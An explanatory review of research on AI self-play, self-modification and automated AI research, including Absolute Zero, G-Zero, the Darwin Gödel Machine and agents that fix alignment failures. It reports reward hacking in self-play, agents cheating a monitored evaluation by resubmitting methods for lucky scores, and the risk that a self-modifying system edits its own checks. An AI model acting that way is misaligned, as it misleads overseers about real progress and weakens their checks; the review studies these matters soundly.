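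Programmers gave AlphaZero the value of a win, draw or loss and the rules of each game, which its search needs to work out what follows from a move. MuZero, a successor from 2019, learned to predict the consequences of moves, but the game program still supplied the legal moves and the result. This small human contribution is enough because a board game has an opponent and a clear winner. Most other tasks have neither, so self-play there needs a source of problems and a way to check the answers.

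### Absolute Zero

Computer code offers both. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model writes coding problems and then solves them. Each problem consists of a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$, and the solver has to work out one of these from the others. Take a program that reverses a list and then removes the first item, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 3]:

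| Exercise | The solver receives | The solver must find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [3, 1, 2] | The output, [1, 3] |
| Abduction | The program and [1, 3] | An input that produces it |
| Induction | Several inputs with their outputs | The program |

An abduction exercise can have many right answers. Here both [3, 1, 2] and [3, 1, 7] are correct, and the computer can confirm this by running the program.

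For deduction and abduction, a round of training goes as follows:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different.
2. A Python interpreter, which runs the code, calculates the output. If the program crashes, the system discards the problem.
3. The model tries the problem several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. As solver, the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. As proposer, it earns a reward that depends on how often the attempts succeeded.
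5. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

The model does not have to supply the answer to the problem it sets, because running the program produces the answer. This avoids the main weakness of self-training, which is that a model's mistaken predictions can become its labels.

### How hard the problems should be

A problem that the solver always gets right has nothing left to teach it, and one that it never gets right provides no successful attempt to learn from. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, Absolute Zero's proposer earns

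$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in August 2025, trains two copies of a language model, one to write questions and one to answer them. Its formula for the questioner, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

$$r_{\text{question}} = 1 - 2\,\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

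where $\hat{p}$ stands in for the success rate. The two formulas favour quite different problems:

| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say that their formula gives the highest rewards to problems of moderate difficulty. The table seems to contradict this, since a single success in eight earns the most. But a proposer that aims for such hard problems will often end up with no successes and no reward. If the solver has a probability $p$ of succeeding on each of $n$ attempts, the proposer's average reward is

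$$1 - p - (1-p)^n$$

where the last term is the reward lost when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, this is highest when $p$ is about 26%. With 64 attempts, the best $p$ is only about 6%, so the number of attempts partly determines how hard the problems become.

R-Zero has a more serious complication because it has no Python interpreter to supply the right answers. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that match that answer. (This is why the table has no entry for zero successes.) If eight attempts split evenly between two wrong numbers, the questioner earns the full reward of 1. It can also earn the full reward with an ambiguous question that has no right answer.

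### What Absolute Zero and R-Zero achieved

Absolute Zero improved models at mathematics, although they practised only on code. A general model with 7 billion weights gained an average of 10.9 percentage points across a set of mathematics tests, and a programming model of the same size gained 15.2. The programming model started 3.6 points behind the general one and finished 0.7 ahead. Models that other teams trained by reinforcement learning on human-selected coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. Absolute Zero also beat earlier systems trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems by 1.8 points, averaged over coding and mathematics.

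Larger models benefited more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. Zhao and colleagues also report that a version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote alarming passages in its reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". They recommend work on safer training.

Wang and colleagues found smaller gains when they ran both systems on newer Qwen3 models. On seven mathematics tests, Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 4-billion-weight model from 42.6% to 46.5%, and R-Zero raised it to 48.9%. An 8-billion-weight model went from 49.3% to 52.7% with Absolute Zero and to 54.7% with R-Zero. R-Zero did better despite its unreliable labels, probably in part because it practised on mathematics itself.

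Absolute Zero improved at mathematics even though nobody wrote a mathematics dataset or a mathematics reward for its training. This is evidence against the human-source claim (that people must build the dataset or reward function), but not very strong evidence, because the models had already learned mathematics from human-written text before self-play began. "Zero data" describes only the later stage of training. People also wrote Python and the reward formulas, but the Python interpreter can check an unlimited number of programs, so nobody had to prepare anything for each new problem.

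### G-Zero and tasks without a checker

In their survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that self-play research is concentrated in fields where a program can check the answers. A program can't check whether a wedding speech is good. A language model can act as judge instead, but such judges are easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could distract from quality. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer only 54% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%. With a rubric listing what to look for, both reached 75%.

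Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, dispense with the judge as well. (Chengsong Huang also led the work on R-Zero.) A proposer model writes a request $q$ and a short hint $h$ on how to answer it well. A generator model first answers without the hint, producing the words $a_1, \dots, a_T$. The system then calculates how much less probable those words would have been if the generator had read the hint:

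$$\delta = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ \log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t}) \big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the generator assigns to a word, given what comes before it. Suppose an answer has three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the hint changes these to 0.25, 0.1 and 0.5. The total change is $\log 2 + \log 4 + 0$, and dividing by three gives $\delta = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the hint contains nothing new to the generator, the probabilities stay about the same and $\delta$ is close to zero.

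The proposer earns a higher reward for a larger $\delta$, so it should learn to propose requests that the generator handles badly, along with hints that would help. The generator then uses the hint to answer each request, and training teaches it to favour that answer over its original one even without the hint.

The formula does not check whether the advice is good. A misleading hint can also change an answer a great deal, and the system will treat the new answer as the better one. Huang and colleagues prove that their method works under idealised conditions, one of which is that the hinted answer is usually better. They train only on the half of the examples with the smallest $\delta$, partly because hints with a large effect may give away the answer.

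This table groups the results into chat, following instructions and competition mathematics, averaging the scores within each group.

| Model and training | Chat | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 8.9% | 52.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 8.0% | 48.0% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, two rounds of G-Zero | 8.5% | 54.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 24.1% | 67.2% | 3.2% |
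| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Zero | 21.7% | 64.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two rounds of G-Zero | 27.9% | 68.0% | 3.7% |

R-Zero made the Qwen model better at mathematics and worse at everything else, while G-Zero produced smaller but more even gains. Over 70% of G-Zero's training examples were requests for advice, writing and other things that are hard to check, so its improvement in mathematics is somewhat surprising. Two rounds are too few to show whether G-Zero would keep improving the model.

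G-Zero also depends on people more than its name suggests. People did not write the training examples, but they anticipated many of the ways the system might go wrong. The proposer's instructions list the kinds of request to write and limit mathematics and logic to about one in six. The researchers penalised hints longer than 200 characters, because the proposer might otherwise earn rewards by being long-winded. They also penalised duplicate questions and filtered out answers that were repetitive or much longer than the original.

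### What happens over long runs

Wang and colleagues reported in September 2026 that all six methods they tested eventually got worse. They studied one 15-round R-Zero run in detail, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. At several points in the run, they had the model attempt the same 500 mathematics problems eight times each.

| Round | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
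|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked at round 4. Wang and colleagues say the decline began in round 9, but their figures show a substantial drop by round 8. After 15 rounds, the model was much worse than after two.

Their warning signal, which measures how much harder each round's text is to predict than the previous round's, is called learnable information gain:

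$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

where $D_t$ is the text from round $t$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average cost per word of predicting a text with a small model fitted to round $t-1$. Suppose 90% of one round's questions are about algebra and 10% about geometry, and the next round's are evenly divided. A predictor fitted to the first round needs an average of 0.47 bits to encode the topic of a question from that round, but 1.74 bits for one from the next, so the gain is 1.27 bits. If the mix stays the same, the gain is zero.

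In the R-Zero run, $C_t$ reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Four better-known measures, including two of output variety, fluctuated with no clear warning sign. The name "learnable information gain" is slightly too strong, because random strings would be hard to predict and so would score highly, though they contain nothing to learn. A high value therefore does not show that training is useful, although a value near zero is a good reason to stop.

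Researchers disagree about why self-play declines. Some blame reward hacking, in which the solver finds ways to score well without getting better. In R-Zero, it can do this by giving the same wrong answer more consistently. Others blame a loss of variety, or the model's shrinking ability to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) that the proposer fails to keep up with the solver, so the problems become too simple or too hard to teach the solver anything. They point out that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write programs that return their input unchanged.

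The R-Zero figures fit the loss-of-variety explanation well, since the number of different correct solutions fell by almost half after the peak. Wrong labels may have contributed, but they cannot fully explain the decline, because Absolute Zero declined too, even though it uses Python to check its answers.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wang and colleagues also give more weight to questions and answers that differ from the previous round's. With neither measure, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2% on the seven mathematics tests. Stopping early raised the average to 52.5%, and adding the weighting raised it to 53.6%. Then adding outside problems similar to those the model got wrong raised it to 55.7%.

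To keep the process going longer, Liu and colleagues propose passing the solver's improvements back to the proposer and the checker, and letting the model grow, or reason for longer, as its problems get harder. They also think the system should look for new material outside itself.

Even a small amount of human material can make the problems more varied. Yu and colleagues had language models write 1,000 requests at a time and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the most varied set, with the equivalent of 12 kinds. When they drew examples from a pool of 175 existing instructions, one method produced the equivalent of 29 kinds, more than the 20 in the pool itself. A self-play system may therefore need people more to add variety to its problems than to teach it.

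### Rewards for curiosity and control

The proposers in these systems earn rewards for setting useful practice problems, whatever the subject. Researchers tried this kind of general reward long before language models, mainly for agents that explore games and mazes. They call it intrinsic because it depends on the agent's own learning or abilities instead of a score for a particular task.

One version rewards curiosity. The agent predicts what it will observe next, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$, and its reward is the size of its error:

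$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 games and other environments using only this kind of reward. The agents often scored well in the games even though the score was not used in training, probably because designers tend to put new scenery and challenges where a successful player will find them.

Curiosity goes wrong when something is permanently unpredictable. Suppose an agent watches a coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is always 0.5, so it earns 0.25 on every toss and never has a reason to leave. Burda and colleagues showed that a randomly changing television in a maze could greatly slow an agent's learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a remedy in 1991, which is to reward the reduction in error instead of the error itself:

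$$r_t = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

where the two errors come from before and after the agent learns from an observation. The coin then earns nothing in the long run, and neither does anything the agent has already mastered. The difficulty is in measuring progress reliably, since errors also go up and down by chance.

Another general reward, empowerment, measures how much control an agent has over its future. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. If $A$ is the agent's action and $S'$ the situation that results, empowerment is

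$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

which is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can have about the outcome. When every action has a certain result, this is the logarithm of the number of different results. An agent in the middle of a grid can move to any of four squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so there are three possible results and 1.58 bits. Locked in a cell one square wide, it has zero. An agent trained to increase its empowerment over longer sequences of actions would tend to pick up keys and avoid traps, without a separate reward for either.

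### Whether a general formula is a new reward function

Szlam and colleagues recorded the complaint that models need a "new" dataset or reward function for each new task. An engineer can write the curiosity formula once and use it in a maze, a racing game and a simulated kitchen. An agent that learns to open doors in the kitchen has gained a new ability without a new reward function, so the complaint as worded is false in this case. The claim that the reward comes from a human is still literally true, since a person wrote the formula, but it means much less when one formula covers many tasks.

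General rewards do not fully answer the criticism, though. A curious agent behaves the same way whether its owner wants the kitchen door open or shut, because its reward formula contains no information about the owner's wishes. Someone still has to specify the task, even if a short instruction is enough once the agent has the necessary skills. General formulas also tend to need repairs. Schmidhuber's version deals with the coin, R-Zero has a penalty for repetition, and G-Zero has penalties for repetition and length. If people have to add a new correction for each new setting, they are still designing rewards.

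### "Reward is enough"

In 2021, Silver and fellow reinforcement learning researchers Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton suggested in *Reward is enough* that an agent could develop all the abilities we associate with intelligence by maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment. A squirrel that has to find enough food needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep them from rivals. Nobody has to provide separate rewards for perception, memory and social skills, because getting food requires all of them. The paper makes similar arguments about language, generalisation and imitation. If this is right, people might not need to provide a new reward function for each ability.

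In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander suggests that the argument that reward is enough might have missed the ability to design reinforcement learning agents. People can do this, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to as well. If reward is enough for everything, there should be an environment in which an agent earns rewards for designing other agents, and a good enough agent should learn to do it. To count as designing, the agent would have to write the code of a new agent. Alexander excludes an agent's ordinary learning, just as a person changed by reading a book has not designed a person.

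Alexander does not claim that machines will fail at this, only that Silver and colleagues generalise from a list of abilities to all of intelligence. A list of successes cannot rule out an exception. Newtonian physics also passed many tests before physicists found the ones it failed. Alexander considers it a useful approximation to say that people themselves are agents maximising reward in the physical world, but thinks the claim would need separate support before anyone could treat it as literally true.

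Part of the challenge has since been met. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues' system discovered an update rule using only the rewards of the agents it trained, and that rule outperformed rules that people had designed. Finding an update rule is an important part of designing an agent, though the system did not write a program. I would no longer count Alexander's example as a strong objection to the general idea.

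A more practical objection is that even if reward is "enough", learning from it may take a very long time. Alexander describes an imaginary agent that receives sums in English and at first replies with random characters. It needs millions of exchanges to happen on a right answer, and billions more to work out what is going on. A reward of 1 for a correct answer may be enough in principle, but a person can make most of these exchanges unnecessary by explaining the task or giving some examples. Self-play with language models is practical largely because they have already learned from human text and can produce some right answers from the start.

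### Schaul's closed system and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a natural setting for a system that needs no further human input, because a computer can check a proof completely. In 2024, Schaul used the Riemann hypothesis to show how such a system might work. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The imagined system contains an agent that reads and writes mathematics, a program such as Lean that checks proofs, a collection $C$ of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection $L$ of lemmas, smaller results that help prove larger ones.

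The agent receives a reward of 1 for each new verified proof of a statement in $C$. It may also formulate its own statements and add them to $L$. Over time it could learn to break theorems into simpler steps and write lemmas that are useful in many proofs, which would help it prove harder statements. It might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis. The checker cannot indicate whether a failed attempt came close, so the agent would have to learn almost everything from easier problems. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem that a system would face in other areas of language.

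A proof appeared two years later, but it was found in a different way. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. It failed, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros are where the hypothesis places them, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Claude drew on decades of work by mathematicians, and Anthropic did not expect its techniques to lead to a full proof.

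Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof on 20 November after several weeks of intensive work with Claude. Alpöge, who had hoped to work on the problem since student days, started by proposing to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards a comparable setting for the real problem. Claude then did much of the technical work, partly in areas of mathematics that Alpöge did not know well, and suggested a crucial quantity in the argument. Alpöge published the proof before mastering all of it.

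The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to read in the time available. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Two of those programs have been mathematically proved to be unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separately written checker found no errors in almost 1.5 million declarations. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check.

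The proof is good evidence against a strong form of the human-source claim. Nobody could have built a dataset of correct proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. General-purpose checkers verified this one, and mathematicians did not need to understand the argument first. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

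But this result doesn't show that self-play alone could have found the proof, because the setup differed from Schaul's closed system. A mathematician chose the problem and contributed ideas throughout, and Claude had learned from a large body of human mathematics. People also wrote Lean and built Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics on which the proof depends. They had stated the hypothesis in Mathlib and checked the wording carefully, which is essential because a proof checker will also accept a proof of the wrong statement. Finally, Alpöge and Claude were looking for a single proof, whereas Schaul's agent would be trained on its successes.

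It also was not clearly a new task in the sense that matters for the criticism. Claude could already write proofs in Lean, and success was measured the same way as for any other theorem. The critics always accepted that a model could become more accurate at its existing task. They probably were not thinking of a task broad enough to include the most famous open problem in mathematics, so they conceded much more than it seemed in 2019.

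Commentators disagree about how far this success will extend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, as arguing that the methods should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including developing better AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. The self-play experiments give some support to Williams's caution. Absolute Zero, which used Python to check its answers, gained 10 points or more on its larger models, while G-Zero, which had no checker, raised average scores by only one to one and a half points in two rounds. Those models were small and the tests were different, so the comparison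 is only a rough guide to what larger systems could do.

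## AI systems that build datasets, reward functions and training code

The complaint that Szlam and colleagues recorded includes no reason why a new dataset or reward function has to come from a human. Preparing data, writing reward functions and editing training programs mostly consist of writing text and code, which language models can do. In Absolute Zero, the model prepares data by writing its own practice problems, and in other systems models do most of the rest of this work.

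### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Students often rewrite their lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a language model to do something similar. Their method, SEAL, has four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, which the researchers call a self-edit. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed to trains in 1958, the model might write that trains used the bridge for at most 26 years.
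2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score is the reward.
4. The model tries several self-edits for each passage, and further training makes it more likely to write ones like the best of them.

The researchers used passages from SQuAD, a standard collection of short texts with questions, and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly after learning from one passage at a time, or from 200 together.

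| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

When a small model trained on one passage, learning to write better self-edits added 7.3 points to its score. This made its self-edits slightly more effective as training data than material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. With 200 passages, SEAL gained 11.6 points over training on the passages alone. Most of that gain came from training on rewritten text, and only 2.8 points came from learning to write better self-edits.

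Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on ARC puzzles, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The model chose the settings for its own test-time training, such as which extra exercises to make from the example grids and how large the training steps should be. After practice on 11 puzzles, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer on eight new ones, up from 20% before practice. However, the researchers had picked puzzles that could be solved with good settings, and a human-designed configuration solved all eight.

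SEAL changes its weights permanently, so learning new material can make it forget what it learned before, a common problem in continual learning. When it learned one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell, though they did not collapse completely. The experiment used no method to prevent forgetting, so replay or a similar technique might help. SEAL is also slow to train, because testing each self-edit means fine-tuning and evaluating a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round with 50 passages took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

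Once trained, SEAL could turn 200 unfamiliar passages into useful training data by itself. The researchers needed questions about those passages only to measure the result. This contradicts the wording of the 2019 complaint, although SEAL had practised the same task during training. That training required passages with questions and reference answers. People also limited SEAL's self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure applies. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rewrites the software around the model.

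### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Other systems rewrite their software without changing their weights. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would need no such user, because it would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. For most changes to a real AI system, nobody knows how to produce such a proof.

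*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests changes to its own code instead of proving that they help. It started with one simple coding agent, a frozen language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of all the working versions. That agent looks at the tests it failed, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then takes a coding test, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code.

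The system is more likely to pick agents that score well and have few descendants, but it can pick any agent in the archive. This matters because a change may only help later. In one run, the line of agents that led to the best one twice got worse before it improved. When the researchers kept only the latest version, a bad change was hard to recover from. Progress soon tapered off when they had the original agent make all the changes.

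Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, which require changes to real Python projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to try several solutions and choose between them. These changes also helped on another test and with another model. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. When the researchers replaced its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same new model.

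The language model's weights never changed, and neither did the rules for running the archive and picking agents. People also chose the tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that an agent which gets better at coding tests will also get better at improving itself, since both involve editing code. That assumption is reasonable for coding, but an agent that improved at writing poetry would not necessarily be better at rewriting its own program.

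### Reward functions written by a program

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite most of its own code, but it still needed an engineer to adapt it before it could take on a new task, a weakness that the critics of 2019 would have recognised. The step that turns failed tests into instructions for the next change was written by people for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the system on two other tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. Its median score was zero on both. After people rewrote the instruction step for these tasks, it scored 0.590 on the paper task and 0.348 on the robot task.

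A hyperagent combines the part that does a job and the part that makes changes in one program, which can edit both. Without any rewriting by people, hyperagents scored 0.710 on papers and 0.372 on robots. These scores were not statistically significantly different from those of the version that people had adapted, so the result is best read as matching the engineers' work. The starting program scored zero on papers only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement there was fairly trivial.

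The robot experiment directly tests the part of the criticism about reward functions. During development, the hyperagents wrote reward functions for walking forward. The researchers then asked for one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. A simulator trained the robot with each function they wrote and measured the height. The starting program scored 0.060, largely because its functions often failed to run. The hyperagents scored 0.372, higher than the 0.348 from a reward function that simply used the measured height. Robots trained on measured height can get stuck standing as tall as they can, whereas the hyperagents' functions almost always taught them to jump.

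People described the robot's goal in words and decided how to measure success, but a program found the reward function that trained it. The 2019 complaint does not separate choosing a measure of success from writing a reward function. The two are nearly the same for a video game, where the score serves both purposes, but the reward function that worked best for the robot differed from the measure of success.

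Hyperagents also got better at making improvements in general. Those developed on tasks involving papers and robots were much better than the starting program at producing software to grade mathematics solutions, a task they had not encountered. But the experiments all used frozen language models, fixed sets of tasks and fixed tests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown improvement that keeps accelerating.

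### When self-modification removes the guarantee of learning

A system that accepts every change that raises its score may not actually be improving. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) works out when a learner can change itself and still be guaranteed to learn.

Suppose a program has to tell faulty machine parts from good ones using a single measurement $x$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It calls a part faulty when the polynomial

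$$w_0 + w_1 x + w_2 x^2 + \dots + w_d x^d$$

is positive. With $d=1$ the rule is a single cut-off. A higher degree allows more cut-offs, up to $d$ of them. With $d=9$, the program can fit any labels at all on ten different measurements, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. It would then be right about all ten parts and no better than chance on the next one.

The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a family of rules can produce every possible labelling. For these polynomials it is $d+1$, which is finite for any fixed $d$. But if the program can raise $d" by one whenever that improves its fit to the examples, with no upper limit on $d$, then the full set of rules it could eventually use has infinite VC dimension.

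Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore look at $\mathcal{G}$, the set of all rules that the system could reach by changing itself. The guarantee they want is that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any small probability $\delta$, some number of examples is enough to find a rule $\hat{h}$ with

$$R(\hat{h}) \le \inf_{h \in \mathcal{G}} R(h) + \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the examples are like. Here $R$ is the error rate on new examples, and the term after the inequality sign is the lowest error rate that rules in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve or approach. They prove that this guarantee exists if and only if the VC dimension of $\mathcal{G}$ is finite. The proof is short, because it applies a classic theorem about fixed families of rules to $\mathcal{G}$. Their main contribution is to identify $\mathcal{G}$ as the right family to look at, instead of the one the system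 is using now.

They also propose a safeguard with two checks. A change must reduce the error on separate validation examples by a set margin, and it must keep the system within a preset family of rules with limited capacity. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least some amount $\tau$, which limits how many changes the system can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best reachable rule has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes.

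The theorem covers the worst case, but large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts, so learning may still succeed without the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that all the examples come from one unchanging distribution. It therefore concerns becoming more accurate at an existing task, which the critics always accepted was possible. It does not limit learning new tasks or require a person to approve each change.

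One reason to keep part of a self-modifying system out of its own reach is that a system able to edit its checks may remove the limit that makes them work. A hyperagent can write any Python program, so checks cannot guarantee that its improvements are real unless someone restricts how it can change itself. For now, the evidence for those improvements comes from tests on tasks it did not use during development.

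### Changing oneself and building a successor

The phrase "improve themselves" can mean that a model reconfigures itself to do something it could not do before, or that it helps to build a different model and remains unchanged.

SEAL reconfigures itself in the ordinary sense, since the model that writes the notes also learns from them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify because each agent edits a copy of its own program while the original stays in the archive, which resembles producing descendants. If the whole archive counts as the system, then the system has changed itself, although the language model inside it is unchanged.

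A model that is frozen after training can still build a better one. If a company's current model prepared all the training data for the next, and that model did the same for its own successor, the series would keep gaining abilities without a person preparing the data. Critics would still be right that no model in the series learned anything after its training. I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", introduced in the 1960s, was about machines that design more capable successors. For predicting what AI will be able to do in a few years, the abilities of the series matter more than whether any one model in it can change.

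### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well AI agents can improve other models. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. These behaviours included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and revealing private information.

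For each failure, several agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and submitted the code to a monitoring model for approval. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one another's code. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods used text that the small model had written.

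On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve. For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, so success depends heavily on having several good tests of the same behaviour.

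For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so included some luck. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either failed to improve the score or damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods on a scale that people cannot match, rather than as a direct comparison. The agents cost about $4 an hour, against the $150 paid to the researchers.

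Monitoring found 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

In most of these experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. One smaller experiment came closer to a model building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had a set of around 2,400 examples that brought the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 itself did not change, but the dataset it wrote achieved much of what a human team's training had, at least on the ten failures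 measured.

### Research without a score to aim for

The agents could try 150 methods because a program scored how well each one worked. Much research has no such feedback, and someone has to decide what is worth trying before there are any results.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They had a Claude model write proposals for AI safety research, which experienced researchers scored before discussing their disagreements in pairs. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had a clear, confident preference, and asked models which proposal was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best result is only weak evidence of skill. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong models in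 other respects, were close to chance.

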